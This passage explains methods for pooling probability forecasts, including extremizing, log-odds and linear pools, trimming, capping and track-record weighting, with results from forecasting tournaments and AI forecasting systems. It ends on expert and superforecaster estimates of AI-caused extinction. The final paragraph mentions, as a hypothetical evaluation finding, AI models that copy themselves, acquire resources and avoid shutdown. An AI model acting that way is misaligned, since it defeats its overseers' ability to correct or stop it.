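The analyst chooses the number *a*. The probability against the event becomes (1 − *p*)^*a* divided by the same denominator, so the denominators cancel when we divide the probability for the event by the probability against it. The new odds are therefore the old odds raised to the power *a*, and the new log odds are *a* times the old log odds. If *a* is 1, the forecast doesn't change. If *a* is above 1, the forecast moves away from 50%, and if it is between 0 and 1, the forecast moves toward 50%.

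| Combined forecast | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 2 | *a* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 69% | 77% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 93% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 98.8% | 99.86% |
| 99% | 99.90% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |

Extremizing can produce an extreme claim that none of the forecasters made. If ten people all say 90% and *a* is 2, the combined forecast is 98.8%.

Anyone who averages log odds before extremizing must first deal with forecasts of exactly 0% and 100%, because their log odds are infinite. Satopää and colleagues studied 166 of the tournament's questions, and every one had received at least one forecast of 0% and at least one of 100%, so someone had been certain and wrong on each question. The researchers replaced these forecasts with 1% and 99%, and found that the exact replacement values made little difference as long as they kept the extreme forecasts from dominating the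 average.

### Two reasons why averages are too cautious

Jonathan Baron, Mellers, Tetlock and two colleagues defended the practice in a 2014 paper, *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Their first reason is that random error pulls the average toward the middle, because errors near the ends of the scale have room to go in only one direction, as with the quiz answers.

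Suppose two forecasters should both say 95%, or 19:1. One states odds nine times too high, which is 99.4%, and the other nine times too low, which is 68%. The errors are the same size in log odds, but the average of the two probabilities is 84%. Extremizing with an *a* of 1.8 raises it to 95%. The log-odds pool gives 95% without correction, so this reason for extremizing matters most to people who average probabilities.

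The second reason applies to both kinds of average. Each person knows only part of what the group knows, and is right to be less confident as a result. Someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question might say 50%, and move further from 50% with each relevant fact they learn. Most forecasters have some of the relevant information but not all of it, so their average falls between 50% and the probability they would give if they had all of it.

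Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) give an example with coins in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see a flip come up heads. Heads is twice as probable with the two-headed coin, so each forecaster's odds that the coin is two-headed rise from 1:1 to 2:1, or 67%. If they saw separate flips, their combined evidence gives odds of 4:1, so the group's forecast should be 80%.

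The average can also be too high. If one forecaster sees heads and the other sees tails on a separate flip, they say 67% and 0%, which average to 33%. But a two-headed coin can't land tails, so the right answer is 0%. In both cases, the forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but their average is too close to the middle.

This explains how overconfident individuals can form an underconfident group. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues sorted the tournament's forecasters into five groups by their self-rated expertise on each question. All five groups were underconfident, with log odds too close to zero on average. The group with the highest self-rated expertise was the least underconfident, as we would expect from the second reason, since its members had less to learn from each other. The researchers warn that the result doesn't show that any individual was underconfident.

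### Adding up independent evidence

In an ideal case, we can calculate exactly how far to push the average. Suppose everyone starts from the same prior, with log odds *L*₀, and then sees different evidence. By Bayes' rule, person *i*'s new log odds *L*ᵢ equal *L*₀ plus the log of the likelihood ratio of their evidence. The difference *L*ᵢ − *L*₀ therefore measures how much that person has learned.

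Suppose also that the pieces of evidence are independent, in the sense that if we already knew whether the event would happen, one person's evidence would tell us nothing about another's. We can then multiply the likelihood ratios, which means adding their logarithms:

*L*(group) = *L*₀ + (*L*₁ − *L*₀) + (*L*₂ − *L*₀) + … + (*L*ₙ − *L*₀)

The group's log odds are the prior log odds, *L*₀, plus the sum of everyone's shifts from *L*₀. This equals the log-odds pool with its distance from *L*₀ multiplied by *n*, the number of people. If the prior is 50%, *L*₀ is zero and this is the extremizing formula with *a* equal to *n*. With any other prior, the pool has to be pushed away from that prior instead of from 50%.

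The table works through three cases, each with three forecasters who agree.

| | Each says 70%, prior 50% | Each says 30%, prior 10% | Each says 2%, prior 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior log odds | 0 | −2.20 | −6.91 |
| Each person's log odds | 0.85 | −0.85 | −3.89 |
| Each person's shift | 0.85 | 1.35 | 3.01 |
| Group log odds | 2.54 | 1.85 | 2.14 |
| Group probability | 93% | 86% | 89% |
| Extremizing away from 50% with *a* = 3 | 93% | 7% | 0.001% |

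In the second case, all three people give the event a 30% chance, but their combined evidence makes it probable. Each has found evidence that is 3.9 times as likely if the event is going to happen than if it isn't, and three such pieces raise the odds from 1:9 to about 6.4:1. Extremizing away from 50% treats each 30% as evidence against the event and lowers the average from 30% to 7%.

The third case shows how much this matters for extreme claims. If an event's base rate is one in a thousand, three people who each say 2% have each found evidence that multiplies its odds by about 20, even though 2% is still low. The group's probability should be 89% if their evidence is independent, but it should stay at 2% if they all read the same report.

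The starting point matters whenever the average falls between the base rate and 50%, because pushing away from one then means pushing toward the other. With a base rate of 20%, this affects only averages between 20% and 50%, but with a base rate of 0.1%, it affects nearly every average below 50%, including most of the extreme ones. In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove more generally that a weighted average of differing forecasts never makes the best use of the forecasters' information. They recommend moving it away from the average outcome, which for yes-or-no events is the base rate.

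IARPA tried to leave out events it considered very likely or very unlikely, which probably helps explain why extremizing away from 50% did well in the tournament. That selection doesn't protect someone who applies the same formula to a rare catastrophe. That person also has to decide what prior the forecasters shared, and people who disagree about a catastrophe often disagree about its base rate too.

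### How overlapping information reduces the push

Forecasters seldom have fully separate evidence. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock gives the example of a president who asks several advisers whether Osama bin Laden is in a certain compound. Each says 70%. If they all used the same information, the combined estimate should be close to 70%. If one relied on satellite images, another on informants and a third on intercepted codes, it should be higher. Tetlock advises extremizing in proportion to the diversity of the forecasters' viewpoints.

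The coin example has the same ambiguity. If both forecasters saw the same flip, the group knows no more than either of them, so the combined probability should be 67%. But each forecaster would also say 67% if they had seen different flips, so the reader can't determine the right combined probability from their forecasts alone.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar built a model to cover the cases in between. They imagine a large pool of tiny pieces of information, some favorable to the event and some unfavorable. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and gives the correct probability based on it. If *N* forecasters each see a share *δ* of the pool, and any two of them have a fraction *λ* of their information in common, the right multiplier for their average is

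*γ* × √(1 − *δ*) / √(1 − *γδ*), where *γ* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*λ*)

The multiplier applies to a scale based on the bell curve, which behaves much like log odds. The model assumes a prior of 50%. The table shows the model's results for three forecasters who each say 70% and see a tenth of the information.

| Information in common | Multiplier | Right answer for the group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 96% |
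| 25% | 2.1 | 87% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 79% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 74% |
| All | 1.0 | 70% |

The push gets smaller as the overlap grows, and disappears when everyone knows the same things. (The first row is above the earlier 93% because the two calculations define separate information differently. In the earlier one, the evidence is like a set of test results that depend on the outcome. Here it is like a set of votes that decide it.)

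Adding more forecasters does little to offset overlapping information. If 100 forecasters say 70% and any two of them share half their information, the model gives 86%, slightly less than it gives for three forecasters who share a quarter. If many experts all say 95% but have read the same papers and talked to each other, their agreement may therefore justify only a small push toward 1.

An analyst can try to estimate the overlap from the forecasts themselves, since people with the same information tend to give similar numbers. The model does this, using how far the forecasts were from 50% to estimate how much each person knew. By this reasoning, close agreement is a reason to extremize less. But forecasters with separate evidence can also agree, as in the coin example, so it is safer to find out what their sources were.

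Under the model, a small push is also more likely to improve the average than to make it worse, except in special cases such as when everyone has the same information. This supports extremizing as a habit, but it doesn't limit how much a push worsens the forecast when the average is on the wrong side of 50%.

### How much accuracy improved

Evidence from the tournament favors extremizing, although the measured gains were modest. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a version with one adjustable number, using more than 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 events. This version beat several widely used ways of combining forecasts.

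The data didn't determine the best value of *a* very precisely. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, quotes a range of 1.16 to 3.92 from that study. A combined forecast of 70% becomes 73% at the low end of this range and 97% at the high end. A combined forecast of 90% becomes 93% at the low end and 99.98% at the high end. The choice of *a* can therefore determine whether the group's forecast is extreme.

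The time-series study by Satopää, Jensen and colleagues covered more questions, and tested each method on questions that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Method | All questions | 30 days or fewer | 31–59 days | 60 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.102 | 0.080 | 0.123 | 0.103 |
| Log-odds average, extremized | 0.090 | 0.064 | 0.120 | 0.090 |
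| Full model without extremizing | 0.089 | 0.064 | 0.106 | 0.092 |
| Full model with extremizing | 0.082 | 0.055 | 0.105 | 0.085 |

All four methods accounted for the age of forecasts. The full model also tracked how the group's opinion changed from day to day. Comparing this model with and without extremizing gives the best estimate of the effect of extremizing, a reduction of about 8%. Extremizing made almost no difference on questions of medium length. The simpler extremized average did no better overall than the full model without extremizing, so handling time well helped about as much as extremizing.

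The simpler extremized average and a more flexible version of the full model were both overconfident, because they pushed forecasts too far toward 0 or 1. The flexible version still scored best on the shortest questions, where there was little uncertainty and overconfidence usually improved the score. Scores also varied a lot from question to question, so 166 questions are too few to rank similar methods reliably.

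Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tested their overlap model on 44 superforecasters and 123 events, of which 23 happened. They used only the forecasts on each event, not the forecasters' track records. The overlap model had the best Brier score, 0.123, compared with 0.128 for the log-odds pool and 0.132 for the average of the probabilities. Always forecasting the base rate of 19% would have scored 0.152.

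Mellers and colleagues don't report a separate gain for extremizing. They credit the team's success to combining statistics with better individual forecasts, which came from training, teamwork and grouping the best people together. Extremizing probably accounted for a small part of the 60% margin over the control group. According to AI Impacts, one superforecaster beat the extremizing algorithm in the second year.

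### Whether the gains lasted

AI Impacts calls extremizing controversial. An unnamed expert it interviewed said that more recent data suggested the algorithm's success in the tournament was a fluke. The expert reasoned that extremizing should usually bring small improvements but sometimes big losses. A few hundred questions might contain too few big losses to give a fair picture.

Extremizing also seems to help some groups much more than others. It helped ordinary forecasters most, while the average of a team of superforecasters often needed little or no push. The overlap model can explain this. Superforecasters know a lot and share it with their teammates, so each forecast already includes most of what the team knows.

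Sevilla also worried that researchers had chosen *a* after seeing the results, since a value picked this way may fit chance features of one set of questions. Sevilla therefore adapted a method by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, who had derived a multiplier from theory. This multiplier depends on the number of forecasters and approaches 1.73 for large groups. It gives the best worst-case guarantee, provided each additional forecaster adds less new information than the one before.

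Sevilla tried the method on 899 resolved questions from the public forecasting site Metaculus. Each row of the table adds one step to the row above.

| Method | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.439 |
| Average log odds instead | 0.130 | 0.410 |
| Give recent forecasts more weight | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Extremize away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Extremize away from the 36% base rate instead | 0.106 | 0.340 |

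Extremizing away from 50% lowered the Brier score by about 4%, and extremizing away from the base rate instead roughly doubled the gain. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than extremizing did. Because the multiplier came from theory and the questions from a different source, this is good evidence that the tournament's gains weren't a fluke. The evidence for using the base rate is weaker because Sevilla calculated it from the same questions, although it seemed fairly stable over time. Neyman cautioned that theory can guide the choice of multiplier but can't replace fitting it to data.

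These tests provide little evidence about averages that are already extreme. With an *a* of 2, a combined forecast of 90% becomes 98.8%. Under the logarithmic score, that change improves the average score only if fewer than about 4% of the events the group puts at 90% fail to happen. Moving from 99% to 99.99% improves it only if fewer than about 1 in 460 of the events put at 99% fail to happen. By the surgeons' 3/*n* formula, supporting a failure rate that low would take almost 1,400 combined forecasts of 99% without a miss, and IARPA asked only 100 to 150 questions a year.

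One of the tournament's questions shows how extremizing can increase the penalty for a miss. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams' average score on the question matched that of a steady forecast of about 15%. Extremizing that 15% with an *a* of 2 would have turned it into 3% and nearly doubled the logarithmic penalty.

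## When an average should be made less extreme, and what one extreme voice does to it

Pushing an average toward 0 or 1 makes sense when the forecasters have separate evidence that points the same way. When their evidence overlaps or conflicts, the average may already be too extreme and need to move back toward the base rate, a correction called antiextremizing. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2022), in *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, studied when each correction is appropriate and tested their method on several public data sets. Their method antiextremized in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set.

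### How shared evidence makes an average too extreme

Lichtendahl and colleagues measure how extreme a forecast is by its distance from the base rate, not from 50%. A combined forecast extremizes the average if both are on the same side of the base rate and the combined forecast is farther from it. Otherwise, it antiextremizes the average.

The "Bayesian ensemble" method works backward from each stated probability to the evidence behind it. It then adds up the evidence, counting the base rate only once, and turns the total back into a probability.

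An earlier version of the paper, *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019), gives a simple example in which two analysts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. They start with no idea how common defaults are, so each would say 50%. Each then looks at two past loans. Under the paper's assumptions, someone who has seen *d* defaults in *n* loans should say (*d* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The first analyst saw two defaults and says 75%, the second saw one and says 50%, and their average is 62.5%.

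If the analysts looked at four different loans, they saw three defaults in four, and the right answer is 4/6, or 67%. But if they had one loan in common, it must have been a default, because the first analyst saw only defaults. Together they then saw two defaults in three loans, so the right answer is 3/5, or 60%. The average is too high in this case because it counts the shared default twice.

Overlap doesn't always call for antiextremizing. If the second analyst had also said 75%, all three loans would have been defaults, and the right answer would have been 80%. The average would still have needed to move away from 50%, but by less than if the analysts hadn't shared a loan.

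The earlier version tested the method on forecasts by three machine-learning models. One data set covered 1,056,724 home loans, of which 8.5% ended in default, and the other covered 72,983 used cars, of which 12.3% were defective. The method antiextremized about a fifth of the time on each data set. It had the best logarithmic score on both, but by small margins. On the loans it scored 0.2327, compared with 0.2329 for a version of the log-odds pool and 0.2347 for the plain average.

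The method made the average less extreme 18% to 73% of the time, so a rule of always extremizing would often move it in the opposite direction from a method that performs well. These percentages don't measure how often the change improved a forecast or how often a panel of people is too extreme.

### Forecasts on both sides of the base rate

The method antiextremized much more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it, a situation Lichtendahl and colleagues call "bracketing". Comparing two pairs of forecasts with the same average shows why. In both pairs, the base rate is 10% and the forecasters have independent evidence.

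| | 2% and 40% | 15% and 27% |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 21% | 21% |
| First person's shift in log odds | −1.69 | +0.46 |
| Second person's shift | +1.79 | +1.20 |
| Total shift | +0.10 | +1.67 |
| Combined forecast | 11% | 37% |

In the first pair, one person has found evidence against the event that is about as strong as the other's evidence for it. The two nearly cancel, so the combined forecast should be close to the base rate. The average is higher, at 21%, because when a probability is near zero, evidence for the event moves it by more percentage points than equally strong evidence against it. Here, one forecast rose by 30 points and the other fell by 8. In the second pair, both people found evidence for the event, so the combined forecast should be higher than either of theirs.

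The log-odds pool gives 10.4% for the first pair, which already includes most of this correction, so bracketing is mainly a problem for the linear pool.

In a comment on *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Neyman, too, suspected that close agreement is a reason to extremize less. This and the finding about bracketing can both be right, because forecasts spread widely on one side of the base rate suggest separate evidence that adds up, while forecasts on both sides of it suggest evidence that cancels.

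### A panel of ten with one extreme voice

Suppose nine people give an event a 5% chance and a tenth person gives it 99%. The log-odds of 5% and 99% are −2.94 and 4.60, so the average log-odds is (9 × −2.94 + 4.60) / 10 = −2.19, which corresponds to a pooled probability of 10.1%. Other pooling methods give very different answers.

| Method | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Log-odds pool, extremized away from 50% with *a* = 2.5 | 0.4% |
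| Median | 5% |
| Average without the highest and lowest forecasts | 5% |
| Log-odds pool | 10.1% |
| Linear pool | 14.4% |
| Adding up independent evidence, with a base rate of 5% | 99% |

The last answer is 99% because nine people who stay at a base rate of 5% have learned nothing, which leaves only the tenth person's evidence. That answer follows if the tenth person's 99% is calibrated and the other nine haven't seen the same evidence, though few readers would accept it.

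The methods also respond differently if the tenth person becomes even more certain:

| Tenth person's forecast | Median | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 14.4% | 10.1% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 14.5% | 12.4% |
| 99.99% | 5% | 14.5% | 15.1% |
| 99.9999% | 5% | 14.5% | 22.0% |
| 100% | 5% | 14.5% | 100% |

The linear pool barely moves, because raising one of ten forecasts from 99% to 100% adds only 0.1 percentage points to the average. In the log-odds pool, each extra nine in that forecast (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) multiplies the pooled odds by about 1.26, and the pooled odds can grow without limit. If the tenth person claimed odds of about 320 billion to one, the pool would reach 50%.

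People are seldom accurate enough to justify those extra nines. In the quiz experiments, the actual odds of being right rose by only 35–40% with each extra zero in the stated odds, when they should have risen tenfold. The log-odds pool therefore gives each extra nine about seven times the weight, on the log scale, that those volunteers' accuracy justified.

A forecast of exactly 100% makes the log-odds pool 100% too, so analysts usually replace it with a slightly lower number. Powell, Satopää and colleagues write in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* that they know of no principled way to choose that number. The choice matters on a small panel like this one, where replacing 100% with 99% gives a pool of 10.1% and replacing it with 99.9999% gives 22%. In their own test of the log-odds pool, Powell and colleagues moved every forecast 0.1% of the way toward 50%, which would give 13.2% here.

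### Choosing the starting point

The 0.4% in the first table is lower than any of the ten forecasts. It results from treating the pool's 10.1% as evidence against the event, which is right only if the forecasters started from 50%. Using the same ten forecasts and the same multiplier of 2.5 with other starting points gives:

| Starting point | Extremized forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 80% |
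| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

The choice of base rate matters more than any other in this example. Someone who isn't sure whether it is 1% or 20% can't usefully extremize this panel's forecasts and would do better to report the unadjusted pool.

A commenter on *Principled extremizing* suggested two ways to find a starting point. One is to use the crowd's forecast from the last time somebody asked the same question. The other is to ask a group of calibrated non-experts first and use their answer as the base rate for the experts. Both suggestions are untested, and the first doesn't work for a new question.

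### Linear pool or log-odds pool

The main argument for the linear pool is that it limits the damage any one person can do. On a panel of ten, nobody can move it by more than ten percentage points. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, explains that the pool's Brier score is also never worse than the average of its members' scores. If the event on our panel doesn't happen, the linear pool scores 0.021, while the ten people average 0.100. If it does happen, the pool scores 0.733 and the people average 0.812.

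Satopää and Ungar object that averages and medians cancel errors but don't add up people's separate evidence.

The linear pool also works badly when most forecasts are close to zero. If the nine people had said 0.01% instead of 5%, the linear pool would be 9.9%, almost all of it from the tenth person's 99%, while the log-odds pool would be 0.04%. The linear pool can't fall below 9.9% if one of ten people says 99%, however good the others' reasons are. That makes sense only if the reader thinks there is about a one-in-ten chance that the tenth person alone understands the problem.

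The log-odds pool reflects the difference between 5% and 0.01%, but an unsupported "practically impossible" can distort it as much as an unsupported "practically certain". If the tenth person said 0.0001% instead of 99%, the log-odds pool would fall to 1.7%, while the linear pool would be 4.5%.

Sevilla's test on 899 Metaculus questions included more methods than the ones described earlier. These versions all gave recent forecasts more weight:

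| Method | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Linear pool, extremized | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Log-odds pool, extremized | 0.111 | 0.350 |

The log-odds pool beat the linear pool, but extremizing nearly closed the gap, which suggests that the linear pool's main fault on these questions was that its probabilities were not extreme enough. Sevilla chose the multipliers for the last two rows (1.60 and 1.55) using the same questions, so those scores are slightly too favorable. About 36% of the events happened, so we can learn little from the test about rare events or about a small panel with one extreme member.

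### Trimming and informed minorities

Trimming means dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging, and the median is its most extreme form. On our panel, dropping one forecast from each end removes the 99% and leaves an average of 5%. The result would be the same if the tenth person had said 100%, misread the question or made a typo.

How much the median improves on the average depends on who is in the group. *AIA Forecaster* compares the two on ForecastBench, a set of yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and public data. For members of the public, with about 49 answers per question, the average had a Brier score of 0.159 and the median 0.145. For superforecasters, with about eight answers per question, the scores were 0.112 and 0.111. Careless extreme answers are probably more common among the public, so the median helps more there by reducing their influence.

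Trimming also throws away what a well-informed minority knows. Powell and colleagues looked for such minorities in the Good Judgment Project's forecasts of 462 events, with about 500 forecasters per event. A minority that strongly disagrees with everyone else creates a long tail on one side of the distribution, so they measured skewness, which shows which side the tail is on. Forecasts near 0 or 1 are skewed even without such a minority, so the researchers subtracted the skewness they would expect from a smooth distribution with the same mean and spread. They then used past questions to determine whether the combined forecast should move toward the minority or away from it.

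The average should have moved toward the minority. The plain average had a Brier score of 0.098, the extremized average 0.061, and the extremized average with the skewness adjustment 0.046. Several kinds of trimmed average did worse than both extremized versions. With the adjustment, the forecast was on the right side of 50% for 95% of questions, up from 91%. The adjustment helped less on 500 general-knowledge statements, lowering the score from 0.107 to 0.098. Powell and colleagues suggest that some questions depend on a decisive fact that only a few people know because it is hard to find.

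This is a good reason not to discard a dissenter automatically. By their measure, our panel of ten leans toward its one high forecast, so the adjustment would raise the combined forecast. But that one forecaster could easily have made a mistake, while 50 people in a crowd of 500 are unlikely to have all made the same one. On a small panel, it helps to ask the dissenter which fact the others might be missing, then check whether the others have considered it.

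### Capping

Capping keeps the dissenter's forecast but limits how extreme it can be. With limits of 5% and 95%, our panel's log-odds pool falls from 10.1% to 8.7%, and its linear pool falls from 14.4% to 14.0%. A cap also prevents infinite log odds, so the log-odds pool would still be 8.7% if the tenth person said 100%.

Whether a cap improves the score depends on how often extreme forecasts are wrong. Lowering a forecast of 99.9% to 95% worsens the logarithmic score by 0.05 points if the event happens and improves it by 3.9 if it doesn't. The cap therefore improves the average score if more than about one in 79 of those forecasts is wrong. Among the Good Judgment Project's individual volunteers, about one in six forecasts made with complete certainty was wrong, so a cap would have improved their scores a lot.

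A cap can also apply to the combined forecast. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) averages forecasts by groups of AI models on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament and limits each average to between 5% and 95% so that the logarithmic score can't be infinite. Removing the cap or tightening it changed the scores slightly but not the conclusions.

This kind of cap suits tournaments whose organizers choose uncertain questions. It would be absurd for an event with a tiny base rate, since it would put the chance that Iceland announces a nuclear weapon next year at 5%. The limits should therefore depend on the base rate as well as on how often people's extreme claims turn out wrong.

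### Weighting people by their record

A reader could give more weight to the people with better records instead of treating all ten equally. The best-known formal version is Cooke's method, named after the risk analyst Roger Cooke. Experts first answer calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. The analyst scores each expert and uses the scores to take a weighted average of their forecasts on the real question.

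*Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (Hanea and Nane, 2019) explains how the calibration score works for yes-or-no events. The analyst sorts an expert's forecasts into ten bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and compares each bin's midpoint with the fraction of its events that happened. The score, between 0 and 1, is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

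The weights can matter more than the choice of pool. If the tenth person's record justified giving them five times the weight of each of the others, the linear pool would rise from 14.4% to 39% and the log-odds pool from 10.1% to 44%. If they instead got a fifth of the weight of each of the others, the linear pool would fall to 7% and the log-odds pool to 6%.

It is hard to get enough questions to justify such weights. Hanea and Nane quote a rule of thumb that each bin needs at least four expected hits and four expected misses. The bin centered on 95% therefore needs 80 forecasts, and all ten bins together need almost 300. A separate bin for claims of 99% would need 400. Hanea and Nane studied 150 participants from another team in the IARPA tournament, and none had answered more than 96 questions. Two versions of the calibration score sometimes differed by more than 0.7 for the same person,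 even among people who had answered more than 20 questions.

The top bin also covers 90% to 100%, so the score can't distinguish someone who says 91% from someone who says 99.9999%. Weighting forecasters by their record helps reduce the influence of generally poor ones, but it doesn't show whether to believe a particular person's 99%.

AI models can answer far more questions than people can, which makes weights easier to estimate. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) estimates the weights for linear and log-odds pools from language models' past forecasts.

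### How AI forecasting systems correct their numbers

Many AI forecasting systems produce several forecasts, combine them and then adjust the result. A common adjustment is Platt scaling, which multiplies the log odds by a number *a* and adds a second number *b*. If *b* is zero, this is the same as extremizing away from 50%.

The system in *AIA Forecaster* runs a language model ten times on each question. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the average of the ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1140, compared with 0.1182 for a single run. The median and a trimmed average scored almost the same as the plain average. Multiplying the log odds by √3, or about 1.73, improved the score to 0.1076. The superforecasters' median scored 0.1110, and the AI system still scored better when the researchers multiplied the superforecasters' log odds by 1.72, the multiplier that worked best for them.

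The ten forecasts came from the same system, so separate evidence can't explain much of this gain. More likely, language models tend to give forecasts too close to 50%. If so, the right multiplier depends on the model and the questions. When the researchers fitted the correction on a different benchmark, the score improved only to 0.1104, which is a little over half the gain.

Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. Raising a forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves the Brier score by only 0.000024 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.008 if it doesn't. One miss therefore cancels the gain from more than 300 hits, so 498 questions of all kinds can't show whether the correction helps near 0 or 1.

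A year later, the same multiplier made another system's forecasts worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested several corrections on forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026.

| Correction | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Multiply log odds by √3 | +1.7% |
| Shrink log odds toward the average for related questions | +2.3% |
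| Shrink probabilities toward the average for related questions | −0.9% |
| Same, with more shrinkage for less stable forecasts | −1.6% |
| Shrink probabilities toward zero | −1.2% |
| Average ten runs | −6.6% |

Neither extremizing nor shrinkage made much difference. But the related questions included each question's opposite, such as both whether a candidate will win and whether the candidate will lose, so their average isn't a base rate, and the test doesn't measure how well shrinkage toward a base rate would work.

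The second number in Platt scaling, which is added to the log odds, can account for the base rate. If the base rate has log odds *L*₀, extremizing away from it is the same as multiplying a forecast's log odds by *a* and adding (1 − *a*) × *L*₀. With a base rate of 10% and an *a* of 2, the added number is 2.2. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits both numbers to past questions, and for ForecastBench it adds a separate adjustment for each of nine sources of questions to allow for different base rates. If past forecasts were too extreme, the fitted *a* can fall below 1 and make new ones less extreme. According to the paper, its estimates of accuracy on past questions may be optimistic, because the data used for fitting can include other forecasts of the same event.

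Yuan and colleagues got their best results by training a small language model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning on a group of related questions and then revise the probabilities. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%. The improvement fell to 2.7% when they gave the model the questions and probabilities without the reasoning.

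## The existential risk tournament: near-zero forecasts about AI

Researchers tested these ways of combining forecasts mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two. A forecast of human extinction by 2100 takes decades to score, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), with Tetlock among the researchers, ran a tournament to collect careful forecasts on such questions anyway.

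The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June through October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war and biological threats. Its 172 questions covered dates from the next few years to 2100. In the first of four stages, everyone forecast in private. They then joined teams, read each other's reasons, argued and revised their forecasts.

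To reward persuasion as well as accuracy, FRI gave cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that tournaments are poorly suited to extinction risks because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. FRI couldn't wait for the outcomes of the distant questions, so it also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and paid them more if they came close. But this rewards participants who predict the group's opinion well, whether or not the group is right.

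*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with FRI's research director about the results. The table shows the median forecasts at the end of the tournament.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |

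The experts in the first row are the AI specialists. Their odds of 1:32 are about eight times the superforecasters' odds of 1:262. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and they were closest on nuclear war.

Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which is strongly interested in extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Both comparisons come from readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters had declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Some of the most worried experts may also have stayed away to spend the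 time reducing the risks. These selection effects could have pushed either group's median up or down by an unknown amount.

### Four months of argument

The two groups hardly persuaded each other. In the private first stage, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.5% and AI experts put it at 6%. By the end, the gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but it had shrunk by only 18% in log odds. The experts' odds were still 8 times the superforecasters', down from 13 times. The superforecasters had also lowered their forecast, moving away from the experts. Karger puts little weight on even this convergence, because news during those months could have caused it.

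Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence by Bayes' rule. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that people strongly worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. That evidence covers only the worried participants, though sceptics could have searched for confirmation in the same way.

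Another possible explanation is that people didn't argue seriously enough, since some participants put in little effort. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a smaller project with 22 people, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group, all experts, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. According to Karger, the two groups came to understand each other's arguments but hardly changed their forecasts.

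The project also looked for events before 2030 that would change people's minds. Even the best question about such an event would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. One candidate was an independent evaluator finding that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said this finding would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance. By Bayes' rule, if it doesn't happen, their forecast should fall only to about 0.09%. A sceptic and a worried expert could therefore still disagree almost as much in 2030, even after following events closely.

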